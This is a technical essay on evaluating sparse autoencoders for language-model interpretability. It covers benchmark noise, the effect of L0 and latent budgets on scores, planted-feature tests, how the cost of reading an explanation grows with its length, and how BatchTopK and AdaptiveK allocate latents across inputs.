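Latents were often easier to interpret at a lower L0. Raising L0 reduced absorption and improved loss recovered and the RAVEL and TPP scores, which were best above an L0 of 400. Sparse probing and SCR scores sometimes peaked at intermediate values. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that no single L0 is best for every task and suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the view that each layer has one correct L0, unless some of the tests are faulty.

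Researchers can't ignore size when they compare SAEs by tasks. Suppose a JumpReLU SAE has a target of 80 active latents but ends up with 120. If it gets a better TPP score than a BatchTopK SAE with 80, the extra latents may be the only reason. Karvonen and colleagues therefore advise training several SAEs of each type with L0 values between 20 and 200, the range in which earlier work found the most interpretable latents, and plotting every score against L0. An advantage that holds at several sizes is also less likely to be due to chance.

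In practice, judging by tasks adds plots with task metrics on the vertical axis but keeps average L0 on the horizontal axis, so all the objections to matching only the average still apply.

### The second budget inside the tests

Most of the tests also limit how many latents they may use for one concept. This limit is different from L0, which is the average number of latents active per token. A probe limited to five latents, for example, picks five and reads the same ones on every text. An SAE with a low L0 may still need hundreds of latents to cover one concept if each latent represents a narrow version of it.

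Removing the same number of latents is a much larger intervention in some SAEs than in others, depending on their L0 and width. Removing 20 latents could take away everything that is active on a token at an L0 of 20, but at most about 3 per cent of what is active at an L0 of 640. Similarly, 20 latents are 0.5 per cent of a dictionary of 4,096 but 0.03 per cent of one of 65,536. Karvonen and colleagues checked whether using a fixed number could explain why SCR scores fell in wider dictionaries. For most SAE types, the fall persisted when they removed more latents or fewer, so the fixed number doesn't fully explain it.

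They chose to report results for 20 removed latents because a person could inspect that many. The differences between types of SAE were similar from 5 to 50 removed latents but not at 500. For SAEs of different widths, the choice can matter much sooner. Chanin ran SCR five times on each of two public SAEs for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, with these average scores:

| Latents removed | SAE with 16,000 latents | SAE with 65,000 latents |
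|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.287 | 0.174 |
| 20 | 0.363 | 0.263 |
| 50 | 0.410 | 0.349 |
| 100 | 0.347 | 0.364 |
| 500 | 0.302 | 0.351 |

The narrower SAE does much better than the wider one when ten latents are removed and worse when 500 are. The difference at 100 is small enough to be noise. The narrower SAE probably does better at ten because the wider one spreads an attribute such as gender over more latents, so removing ten leaves more of the attribute in place. The narrower SAE is therefore the better choice for someone who plans to inspect ten latents by hand, but a reader who saw only the result for 500 would choose the wider one.

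### Tests with planted features

SynthSAEBench avoids choosing a task because all 16,384 features in its artificial data are known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried to make the data realistic. About two thirds of the features form 128 family trees, in which a feature can be present only if its parent is, and siblings never occur together. Each activation has 768 numbers, so the features have to overlap. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, since SAEs for language models probably can't cover every feature either.

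One score, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), pairs latents with features and averages the similarity of their directions. The other, F1, treats each latent as a detector of the feature it resembles most. It combines precision, the share of a latent's activations that are correct, with recall, the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent catches:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

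Precision falls and recall rises as L0 increases. Suppose a feature is present in 100 samples. At a low L0, its latent might be active on 80 of them and on 5 others, which gives a precision of 0.94, a recall of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.86. At a high L0, it might be active on 95 of them and on 30 others, which gives a precision of 0.76, a recall of 0.95 and an F1 of 0.84. The F1 scores are almost the same, but someone who must not miss the feature would choose the high L0, while someone who has to check every sample the latent flags would choose the low one.

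Supervised probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled examples of each feature, reached an F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAEs. The probes had an advantage because SAEs are trained without those labels. Still, the result shows that a simple weighted sum could recover the information and that the SAEs didn't find all of it.

### A better search that finds worse features

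Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time, reconstructed best of all on this data. Starting with the whole activation, $r_0 = x$, each step picks the latent whose direction fits the remainder best and subtracts its contribution:

$$i_t = \arg\max_i\; d_i \cdot r_t, \qquad r_{t+1} = r_t - (d_{i_t} \cdot r_t)\,d_{i_t}$$

For the activation (3, 1), three latents with directions (1, 0), (0.8, −0.6) and (0, 1) have fits of 3, 1.8 and 1. A rule that took the two best fits would use the first two latents and rebuild the activation as (4.44, −1.08). Matching Pursuit takes the first latent, which leaves (0, 1), and then the third, which fits this remainder exactly and brings the error to zero.

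The latents Matching Pursuit learned still matched the true features poorly, by both MCC and F1. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the length of the activations from 256 to 1,536 numbers. Shorter activations force the features to overlap more. As overlap increased, the other SAEs explained less of the variance, but Matching Pursuit explained more, even though its MCC and F1 fell. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that Matching Pursuit uses chance overlaps between features to lower the error without learning the features themselves.

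Matching Pursuit takes the same number of steps on every input, yet it reconstructed better than BatchTopK and JumpReLU, which can vary the number of latents from input to input. On this data, choosing better latents mattered more for reconstruction than varying their number. SynthSAEBench can't isolate the effect of varying the number, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test plain TopK.

A test with known features isn't neutral, because its designers choose what the artificial data looks like. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost no features in the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues but did reasonably well on SynthSAEBench. One likely reason is that Korznikov and colleagues packed features more tightly, with an average of 20 in 100 numbers, whereas SynthSAEBench has 34 in 768. Rankings can also change within SynthSAEBench. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso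 made the strength of each feature vary much more between samples, the old penalty-trained SAEs had the best MCC.

SAEBench and SynthSAEBench report only average L0, not how explanation size varies between inputs. With planted features, researchers could easily compare $k(x)$ with the true number of features in each sample, because that number is known.

### How much of a score is noise

In 2026, Chanin audited six of the SAEBench measures with three tests. The first measures how much a score changes when researchers evaluate the same SAE again. The second uses artificial data to check whether a better score means better features. The third checks whether scores improve during training and whether they can distinguish SAEs that differ only slightly.

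For the repeat evaluations, Chanin scored one public SAE five times, changing only the random seed. If the scores have a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two SAEs evaluated once each is reliable at the usual 95 per cent level only if it exceeds

$$t_{0.025,\,4}\,\sqrt{2}\;s \approx 3.93\,s$$

The factor $\sqrt{2}$ accounts for the noise in both scores. The multiplier $t$ is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$.

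| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Newer probing test (sae-probes), one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Karvonen and colleagues remove 20 latents for their main results. At that setting, the average TPP score was 0.045 and the formula gives a smallest reliable difference of about 0.06, so the test could not reliably distinguish an SAE with an average score from one that scored zero. The newer probing test distinguishes SAEs far more reliably, probably because it uses 113 datasets instead of 5 and tunes its classifiers more carefully.

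Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the artificial data and compared their ranking on each measure with their ranking by MCC. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Sparse probing did well, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.87 when 16 latents were available. TPP had a correlation of −0.03 with ten latents removed. SCR had a correlation of 0.65 with ten removed but −0.64 with 500 removed, where better SAEs tended to score worse. Even with ten removed, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

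Some of the steadier measures do not test the SAE's decoder. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a public SAE, so that its latents contributed the wrong directions to the reconstruction. The scores for sparse probing and automated interpretability stayed at 0.86 and 0.79, because these tests depend only on when latents are active. The score for RAVEL, which uses the decoder directions to change the model's output, fell from 0.70 to 0.29.

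Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens and tested them at 27 points during training. TPP scores fell in all four SAEs when the test removed 50 latents or more. SCR scores fell in both BatchTopK SAEs even with ten removed, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. Chanin takes this as a clear sign that the measures are faulty. A falling score alone doesn't prove that, since longer training might really spread a concept over more latents. But together with the results on artificial data, it is good reason to distrust both measures, and Chanin advises against using them. TPP and SCR are two of the five tests that Matryoshka SAEs won, but the Matryoshka lead on known features doesn't depend on them.

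### Small margins between allocation rules

Scores vary with the training run as well as with evaluation noise, because two runs of the same method produce different SAEs. This is why only seven of 34 measures clearly separated the four Matryoshka variants in Chanin's comparison. For each measure, Chanin divides the variation into differences between variants, differences between training runs of one variant, and changes from one checkpoint to the next. Differences between variants accounted for more than a fifth of the variation in each of the seven, a share that pure noise would produce less than once in a thousand tries. The seven were three measures of reconstruction, the share of latents that are ever active (which Chanin groups with them), the newer probing test with one and with five latents, and RAVEL. For the original form of single-latent sparse probing, the variant accounted for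 5 per cent of the variation and the training run for 71 per cent.

The measures also gave similar rankings of the SAEs only when the SAEs were very different from each other. The average rank correlation between measures was 0.44 for the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs and 0.08 for the four Matryoshka variants.

A 0.01 lead on single-latent probing is therefore very weak evidence that BatchTopK has better features than TopK. By Chanin's formula for repeated runs, establishing a gap of that size takes about eight evaluations of each SAE, and even then it shows only that those two SAEs differ. To compare the allocation rules, researchers would have to train several SAEs with each rule at matched L0 and compare the gap between rules with the gaps between training runs, which few papers do.

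Small differences in reconstruction are easier to trust, since squared error put the four Matryoshka variants in the same order in all three training runs. The advantage that Bussmann and colleagues found for BatchTopK over TopK is in reconstruction, so it is probably real even where it is small. But critics consider reconstruction only a stand-in, and the most repeatable scores are the least informative about whether the features are right. The scores closest to what users want are mostly the noisiest.

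The same noise weakens the evidence that better reconstruction doesn't help with tasks. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) briefly retrained finished SAEs to preserve the language model's predictions as well as its activations, which removed 20 to 50 per cent of the extra loss that the SAEs caused. For ReLU SAEs, sparse probing and RAVEL scores improved but SCR scores fell, and Karvonen called the overall results mixed. Given the audit's results, the fall in SCR is weak evidence that the retraining did harm.

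### Whether SAEs are useful for these tasks

A test can be precise and still compare SAEs on a task that other methods do better. According to Chanin's summary, Kantamneni and colleagues found in 2025 that probes built on SAE latents did worse than plain logistic regression on the model's activations. They tested conditions where SAEs might have been expected to help: few examples, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. Google DeepMind reported a similar failure that year on a safety-related probing task, and said in the same update that its interpretability team was giving SAE research a lower priority. Another group found that prompting a model steered its output better than SAEs did. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that other methods beat SAEs on several SAEBench tasks, but they keep those tasks to cover a wider range of abilities.

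Korznikov and colleagues ask whether the tests detect learning. They trained SAEs with one component either fixed at random values or kept close to its random starting values, and trained the rest normally. These SAEs came close to ordinary ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. The probing gap of 0.03 is smaller than the smallest reliable difference Chanin found for single-latent probing.

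The SAEs in this comparison were only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still have 36 per cent of its squared length outside that starting direction, and the encoder was free to adapt. When Chanin made all the weights random and matched only L0, scores fell from 0.86 to 0.74 on five-latent probing and from 0.70 to 0.29 on RAVEL. So the tests can separate a trained SAE from an untrained one, but they have trouble separating a fully trained SAE from a partly trained one. Even the untrained SAE scored 0.69 on automated interpretability, but that test uses ten random texts for every four that activate the latent, so a judge that always answered "inactive" would be right about 71 per cent of the time.

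Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same weakness by cutting the training data. SAEs trained on 5 million tokens scored close to those trained on 500 million on loss recovered, sparse probing and TPP. But when they paired the latents of two BatchTopK SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, only 2 per cent closely matched in both encoder and decoder weights. The share rose to 17 per cent with 25 million tokens and 29 per cent with 50 million. Two SAEs can therefore perform about equally well on tasks while giving a reader different explanations. A mismatch doesn't prove that the SAE trained on less data is wrong, because the one trained on more data isn't a ground truth.

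Defenders of SAEs can reply that most of these tasks favour supervised probes. Training a probe requires choosing a concept in advance and having labelled examples of it, while people use SAEs largely to discover concepts they haven't thought of. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, the features exist by construction, yet SAEs still did worse than probes (0.88 to 0.974). SAEs can therefore fall short even when the assumptions behind them are true, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso see as a reason to improve SAEs, not to abandon them. But an SAE meant for discovery has to recover features that nobody has labelled, and the tests with labelled concepts cover only a small fraction of any SAE's latents.

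## How the cost of an explanation grows with its length

Somebody has to read explanations to discover features that nobody has labelled, so length matters even to researchers who judge SAEs only by results. The earlier estimate of 89 hours for 1,000 tokens assumed that every latent takes equally long to read. If that assumption is wrong, explanations from two methods with the same average L0 can take different amounts of time to read.

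### When the average is enough

Write $c(k)$ for the cost of reading an explanation with $k$ parts, in seconds or any other unit. If cost rises in a straight line, $c(k) = a + bk$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[c(k(x))] = a + b\,\mathbb{E}[k(x)]$$

and only the average size matters. The constant $a$ covers fixed work, such as reading the input itself.

The straight line is also the only cost for which this holds. Suppose average size determined expected cost for every possible distribution of sizes. A method that always uses $k$ parts would then have to cost the same as one that uses $k-1$ parts on half of all inputs and $k+1$ on the other half:

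$$c(k) = \tfrac12\big[c(k-1) + c(k+1)\big]$$

Rearranging gives $c(k+1) - c(k) = c(k) - c(k-1)$. Each additional part adds the same amount to the cost, so the plot of cost against length is a straight line.

Varying the size of explanations around a given average raises the expected cost if each additional part adds more cost than the last, and lowers it if each adds less, as with the bits needed to name a set of latents. For example, if an explanation with $k(x)$ parts has cost $k(x)^2$, the expected cost is the square of the average size plus the variance of $k(x)$.

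The cost of an explanation could plausibly grow with the square of its length if a reader has to work out how parts interact, because $k$ parts form $k(k-1)/2$ pairs. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, kept or removed sets of SAE features and measured how the language model's behaviour changed. In all 18 settings, a prediction that included pairs of features ranked new combinations better than one that only added up individual effects. When they steered a model on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, including pairs raised the agreement between predicted and actual rankings from 0.59 to 0.78. But individual effects explained more of the behaviour for SAE features than for rotated versions of the same directions. A reader who is content with a rough prediction can therefore add up only the individual effects.

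### Two methods that average 32 parts

Suppose method A uses 32 parts on every input, while method B uses 16 parts on 90 per cent of inputs and 176 on the other 10 per cent. Both methods average 32 parts per input, since 0.9 × 16 + 0.1 × 176 = 32.

| Summary of explanation size | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 32 | 32 |
| Median | 32 | 16 |
| 95th percentile | 32 | 176 |
| Mean square | 1,024 | 3,328 |
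| Mean number of pairs | 496 | 1,648 |
| Share of inputs with at most 64 parts | 100% | 90% |

If every part takes the same time, the two methods take equal time on average. If time grows with the square of length, B takes 3.25 times as long as A on average. Someone who looks up a single random input will probably prefer B, since nine times out of ten its explanation is half as long as A's.

How the two methods compare depends on how many parts a reader can handle. A reader who can handle up to 64 can use all of A's explanations and 90 per cent of B's. If the limit is 20, the reader can still use 90 per cent of B's but none of A's.

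A limit doesn't always make B more expensive either. Suppose explanations with more than 64 parts go to a specialist, and each referral costs as much as reading $P$ parts. B then costs 14.4 + 0.1$P$ per input and A costs 32, so B is cheaper if a referral costs less than reading 176 parts.

Readers may also give up partway through a long explanation. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), an experiment on whether explanations change people's decisions, found that the vast majority of participants did not read every explanation in detail. If readers stop after 64 parts, they read an average of 20.8 parts per input with B and 32 with A. A study that measured only reading time would find B faster, although readers had left 35 per cent of B's parts unread.

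### Choosing a summary for a purpose

The mean explanation size is useful for estimating the total effort of reading many explanations, provided that effort grows roughly linearly with size. Other purposes require the distribution of sizes. Let $F(t)$ be the share of inputs whose explanations have at most $t$ parts. If human reviewers have a fixed limit of $L$ parts, the relevant number is $F(L)$, the share of explanations they can use.

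Someone auditing hard cases needs to know how long the longest explanations are. One option is a quantile, the smallest size that covers a share $q$ of inputs:

$$Q(q) = \min\{t : F(t) \ge q\}$$

A quantile doesn't show how much longer the explanations beyond it are. Suppose a third method, C, uses 16 parts on 96 per cent of inputs and 416 on the rest. It also averages 32. Its 95th percentile is 16, the lowest of the three methods, even though it produces the longest explanations. The tail mean, which averages the sizes above a quantile, avoids this problem:

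$$M(q) = \frac{1}{1-q}\int_q^1 Q(u)\,du$$

For the longest 5 per cent of explanations, the tail mean is 32 for A, 176 for B and 336 for C. An auditor should still check whether the inputs with long explanations are the hard ones by comparing explanation size with error on each input.

If one method's explanations are no longer than another's at every quantile, its average cost is no higher, provided cost never falls with length. Sorting both methods' explanations by size and comparing them rank by rank shows why. The full curves of $F(t)$ are then enough to compare the methods, with no further assumption about readers. But if two different distributions have the same average L0, their curves must cross, because a method that was shorter at some quantiles and never longer would have a lower average. The comparison then depends on how much long explanations cost.

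A weaker test is still available. If one method's tail mean is no higher than another's at every $q$, its average cost is no higher either, for any cost that rises with length at a rate that never falls. Method A passes this test against both B and C, and a method with a fixed size passes it against any other method with the same average size. The test is more informative for two methods whose explanation sizes both vary, such as BatchTopK and JumpReLU. Researchers already compute $k(x)$ for every token to get average L0, so publishing the distribution would take almost no extra work.

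### Error bars when tokens share a document

All these summaries are estimates from a sample of text, and tokens from the same document tend to have explanations of similar size. For example, explanations may be large throughout a page of dense legal argument. A thousand tokens from ten documents therefore give a less precise estimate than a thousand tokens that each come from a different document. The usual standard error, the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{T}$, assumes independent tokens, so it is too small.

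A clustered standard error adds up the deviations within each document before squaring them. With $T$ tokens in $G$ documents, it is

$$\text{SE}(\bar k) = \frac{1}{T}\sqrt{\frac{G}{G-1}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\Big(\sum_{x \in g}\big(k(x) - \bar k\big)\Big)^2}$$

If the tokens in a document all lie above the average, their deviations add up and raise the standard error, whereas unrelated deviations mostly cancel. For documents of equal length $n$ with a correlation $\rho$ between tokens, clustering multiplies the standard error by about $\sqrt{1 + (n-1)\rho}$.

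Even a small correlation can greatly increase the standard error. Method B has a standard deviation of 48. With 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.13. If the correlation is 0.05, the clustered standard error is 0.36, or 2.7 times as large. Language-model evaluations have a similar problem when researchers sample several answers to the same question. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing these evaluations, cites *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for the finding that clustered standard errors can be more than three times the usual ones.

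The clustered formula also works for the share of explanations under a limit. Researchers replace $k(x)$ with 1 if the explanation is within the limit and 0 if it isn't. For quantiles and tail means, the simplest method is to resample whole documents:

1. Draw $G$ documents at random from the original $G$, allowing repeats, and keep all the tokens in each.
2. Calculate the quantile or tail mean for both methods on these documents, and take the difference.
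3. Repeat this a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the differences.

Using the same documents for both methods removes variation that affects them equally, but quantiles can still be unstable. Method B's 90th percentile is 16 if slightly less than 10 per cent of the sampled tokens have long explanations and 176 if slightly more do, so its error bar could run from 16 to 176. The mean of the longest 10 per cent would barely change. Estimating extreme tails takes many documents, because a million tokens may include only a handful of documents with very long explanations. These error bars cover variation from the choice of text but not variation between training runs.

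Correlation within documents also matters to people who read explanations for whole passages. If the sizes of B's explanations were independent from token to token, short and long ones would largely balance out, and the total for 128 tokens would average 4,096 parts with a standard deviation of 543, or 13 per cent of the average. With a correlation of 0.05, the standard deviation rises to 36 per cent. For a single token it is 150 per cent, so variation in size matters most to people who look up individual tokens.

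### What experiments with readers have measured

The largest set of experiments shows that longer explanations can be harder to use, but it doesn't show how fast the difficulty grows. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model used either two features or eight, and only some participants saw how it weighted them. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model predicted its output best, and those who saw the weights of the eight-feature model did worst. A second experiment with 750 people gave the same result.

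Participants followed the two-feature model's predictions no more closely than those of an eight-feature model with hidden weights. Seeing the weights made people worse at correcting the model's price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, but the number of features had no clear effect on how well they corrected it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, because the harm essentially disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual layout. The experiments tested only two sizes, so they can't show whether the cost of an explanation grows linearly with its length.

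Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, timed people as they used lists of 2, 5 or 10 lines, which gave rules about which foods or medicines suited fictional aliens. The study recruited 900 people for six experiments, but the analysis of the two on explanation size included only 59 and 69, mainly because many others had failed the practice questions. Each additional line added about 1.0 seconds to the response time for foods and 1.2 for medicines. Length had no clear effect on accuracy.

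These slopes come from a regression that assumes a straight line, so they can't show whether the relationship is curved. They also don't generalise well across experiments. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier study by most of the same researchers, found that each additional line added 3.3 to 3.8 seconds, about three times as much. The 161 people analysed in its two experiments on size only had to check a given answer, whereas participants in the later study also had to work out answers and judge the effect of a change.

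The kind of part mattered more than the number of lines. In separate experiments by Lage and colleagues, each newly defined concept added about six seconds. An unfamiliar latent is probably closer to a new concept than to another line of familiar words, because the reader has to learn what it stands for. Readers were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when a concept's definition was written into the rules than when the concept had its own name and line. Replacing several parts with one named group can therefore shorten an explanation without making it quicker to use.

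The best evidence on how cost grows with length comes from explanations of image classifiers. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) assigned 125 participants to see either explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts or example images. Those given concepts had to mark which ones were present in each of ten images, then guess which of four classes the model had chosen.

| Concepts | Median time per image | Share of present concepts recognised | Accuracy of the class implied by participants' marks |
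|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |

Time rose almost linearly with the number of concepts. Going from 8 to 16 concepts added 1.26 seconds per concept, and going from 16 to 32 added 1.17. This is partly because the task required participants to judge each concept separately.

If a quarter of the listed concepts are present in an image, participants with these recognition rates would miss about 0.6 of 2 concepts with the shortest list, 1.6 of 4 with the middle one and 3.5 of 8 with the longest. The first doubling of length nearly triples the number of misses, and the second slightly more than doubles it. If missed concepts add to the cost of an explanation, that cost can rise faster than length even when time doesn't.

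The results also provide little information about explanations as long as B's longest, which has 176 concepts. A straight line through the times for 8 and 32 concepts gives 219 seconds for 176, while a slightly bent curve that fits all three times exactly gives about 125. A and B both average 46 seconds per input with the straight line, but B's average drops to 37 with the curve while A's stays the same. A bend too small to notice between 8 and 32 concepts can therefore determine whether the two methods tie or B has the lower average.

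Participants also chose between explanations of different lengths after seeing how often each matched the model. The most popular lengths were 16 concepts (33 per cent), 8 (28 per cent) and 32 (21 per cent), while only 6 per cent chose 64. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* recommends staying under 32. That limit is a reasonable guide to what people prefer, but it doesn't show the length at which explanations become too long to use, because nobody in the study worked with a list of 64.

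### Parts that readers can skip and parts they need

Readers don't always need the whole explanation. Piltaver et al. (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible*, gave 52 to 69 data-mining researchers, staff and students questions about decision trees, which classify an animal through a series of questions. Answer times depended most on how many steps the reader had to follow. The total number of endpoints mattered less, and only when the question was nontrivial. A large circuit may likewise be manageable for someone who needs to follow only one route through it. Counting all its edges would then overstate the effort of reading it.

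Piltaver et al. also found that the share of correct answers stayed level for questions that took up to about ten seconds, then began to fall for slower ones. Cost may start to rise faster at that point, although slow questions may also be harder for other reasons.

Explanations can also be too short. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, showed 110 people only the highlighted words of film reviews and asked whether each review was positive. With 10 per cent of the words, people were right 61 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for randomly chosen words. Accuracy improved with length and began to level off at about 40 per cent of the text. The experiment measured how much longer explanations help readers, not how long they take to read. Still, it shows that counting the explanations under a length limit is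 a flawed measure, because an explanation too short to be useful still counts as a success.

*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) likewise questions the assumption that people prefer shorter rules or understand them better. Grouping details can also matter. In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (2026), how an explanation simplified irrelevant details affected answer time and accuracy.

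Other timing studies mostly confirm that people take longer when there is more to read. Response time rose with text length in all three experiments of *Evaluating self-attention interpretability through human-grounded experimental protocol* (2023), which used a linear model. In a clinical task, *Fool Me Once?* (2024) found that decisions took 36.0 seconds without an explanation and 43.1 seconds with a combination of text and images. Its analysis left out the 5.1 per cent of cases that took more than two minutes, on the assumption that the participant had been interrupted. Excluding these cases is sensible for estimating a typical time, but it can also remove the slow readings that would show time rising sharply with length. Reporting median times can hide such a rise too.

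### SAE features, circuits and automated readers

None of these experiments used SAE latents or circuits, and studies of people using SAEs have mostly looked at other questions. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) observed participants in two-hour sessions as they searched a table of SAE features, which they could rank and filter, for features linked to a predicted label, such as "Sports", or to the model's mistakes. Someone who searches this way may open only a few features, however many are active on each input, in which case average L0 is a poor measure of their effort.

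Researchers are trying to reduce the labour of interpreting circuits. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups the features in an attribution graph so that people have fewer labels to write. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model, GPT-5 mini, to annotate the graphs. Its tests covered 15 reference graphs and a simple task about capital cities. The method ignores where features occur in the prompt and how they influence one another, both of which human readers often use.

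Cost can grow differently for automated readers than for people. If a model labels each feature in a separate request of similar length, cost grows linearly with the number of features. If it reads the whole graph at once, the graph must fit within its context window. *Agentic-imodels* (2026), which develops interpretability tools for AI agents, limits computation instead of text length in one of its tests, which checks whether a model can be evaluated in at most $N$ operations.

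An automated reader could also make much longer explanations easier to test. Researchers could give it 16, 32, 64, 128 and 176 latents from the same SAE, have it predict the language model's output, and record its errors and the computation it used. To find out whether human readers' results change with length in the same way, they would still need to test people at several of those lengths, including the longest.

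## Whether the extra budget goes to the inputs that need it

Long explanations are easier to justify if they go to the inputs that need them. BatchTopK used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others, and Bussmann and colleagues read the histogram of latents per token as evidence that it gives more latents to complex samples. Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *SoftSAE*, call the same kind of variation "largely incidental". They argue that many high values on one input may come from redundant latents or noise, not from many distinct concepts. Either explanation would produce a wide histogram, so its shape can't show which is correct.

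Redundancy can inflate the count because the directions in a dictionary overlap. Suppose a token's other active latents leave a remainder $r$. Adding a latent with value $v$ and a direction $d$ of length one lowers the squared error by

$$2v\,(d\cdot r) - v^2$$

If no other latent covers that direction, $d\cdot r = v$ and the gain is $v^2$. If other latents already cover half of it, the gain is zero, and if they cover more than half, the extra latent makes the reconstruction worse. If $v$ is large enough, BatchTopK keeps the latent in all three cases. Training discourages keeping unhelpful latents on average, but it can still happen on a particular token.

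Saying that an input needs more latents can mean that the next one would remove a lot of error, or that the input contains many concepts. BatchTopK is trained to reduce total error, so at best it gives the extra latents to inputs that need them in the first sense.

### What the start-of-text token contributes

The start-of-text token causes the low peak for both BatchTopK and Mutual Choice, and moving latents away from it frees only a small part of the budget. Bussmann and colleagues used sequences of at most 128 tokens. In a full-length sequence, giving the start-of-text token no latents would leave each of the other 127 tokens with only 0.8 per cent more. Ayonrinde used sequences of 64 tokens, which raises the limit to 1.6 per cent.

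In the TopK SAEs that Stępień and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B, doubling the number of latents from 20 to 40 cut the unexplained variance by 17 per cent. At that rate, 0.8 per cent more latents would cut it by about 0.2 per cent. *Priors in Time* compares TopK and BatchTopK on the same language model and reports a much larger gap, with BatchTopK's error lower by 1.9 per cent on stories, 3.2 per cent on code and 3.5 per cent on web text. With sequences of 128 tokens or more, the start marker would explain about a tenth of that gap at most. This estimate ignores the marker's own error, which could add a lot to the total if its activation vector is very long. Dropping the marker from the evaluation and comparing the methods again would test this directly.

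Images provide another check because they have no start marker. Stępień and colleagues also trained SAEs on CLIP, a model that gives each image a single activation. BatchTopK used more latents than its target on CLIP, so it has to be compared with TopK at the same measured size. After allowing for the bend in TopK's curve, BatchTopK explained roughly 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points more of the variance. Some of the gain from uneven division therefore does not come from start markers.

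### Long activations and a single threshold

A global threshold can also give an input more latents just because its activation has a large norm. How many more depends on how quickly the latents' values decrease from largest to smallest. If the $j$-th largest value is $c/\sqrt{j}$, where $c$ is proportional to the activation's norm, a threshold $\theta$ keeps $(c/\theta)^2$ latents. An activation with a 10 per cent larger norm then gets 21 per cent more latents.

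Using more latents for activations with larger norms makes sense when the goal is to reduce squared error, because those activations have more error to remove. But a token with 39 latents doesn't necessarily contain more concepts than one with 32.

Scaling all activations to the same length removes this effect. Ayonrinde did this, and the number of latents still varied between tokens, so length can't be the only cause of variation. The BatchTopK paper doesn't mention scaling in its experimental details, so checking whether length affected its histogram requires reading the published code.

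Even when activations have equal lengths, the number of latents above the threshold isn't a good measure of complexity. Suppose an activation of length one consists of $m$ perpendicular features in equal amounts, so each has a value of $1/\sqrt{m}$. With a threshold $\theta$ of 0.2, an activation with 16 features keeps all of them because each has a value of 0.25, while one with 36 features keeps none because each has a value of about 0.17. No activation of length one can have more than $1/\theta^2$ perpendicular latents above the threshold, which is 25 here. Features in real activations are less evenly sized, but the example shows how the two kinds of need can conflict. Each latent on the more complex input removes less error, so a rule that minimises total error gives that input fewer latents.

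### Setting the size by complexity

Researchers can also estimate an input's complexity first and set the size accordingly. Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, had the language model GPT-4.1-mini score texts from 0 to 10 on six aspects, with the most weight on density of ideas, vocabulary and syntax. They then trained a linear probe to predict the score from the activation of the text's last token. On Gemma-2-2B, the correlation between predicted and actual scores reached 0.81 at the best layer. A formula converts the predicted score $c$ into a number of latents between 20 and 320:

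$$k(x) = 20 + \frac{300}{1 + e^{-6(c/10 - 0.5)}}$$

A text with a predicted score of 9.19 gets 298 latents, and one with a predicted score of 3.18 gets 95. Errors in the probe's predictions carry over to the budget. The second text's actual score was 1.2, which would have given it only 48 latents.

Yao and colleagues first train the probe, then the SAE with the probe frozen, then both together with a penalty that keeps the probe close to its original weights. They report lower reconstruction error at equal average size than seven other types of SAE, including BatchTopK, on language models of many sizes. All the SAEs in that comparison trained on only 250,000 activations, a two-thousandth of the data in SAEBench, so the ranking may partly reflect which method learns fastest.

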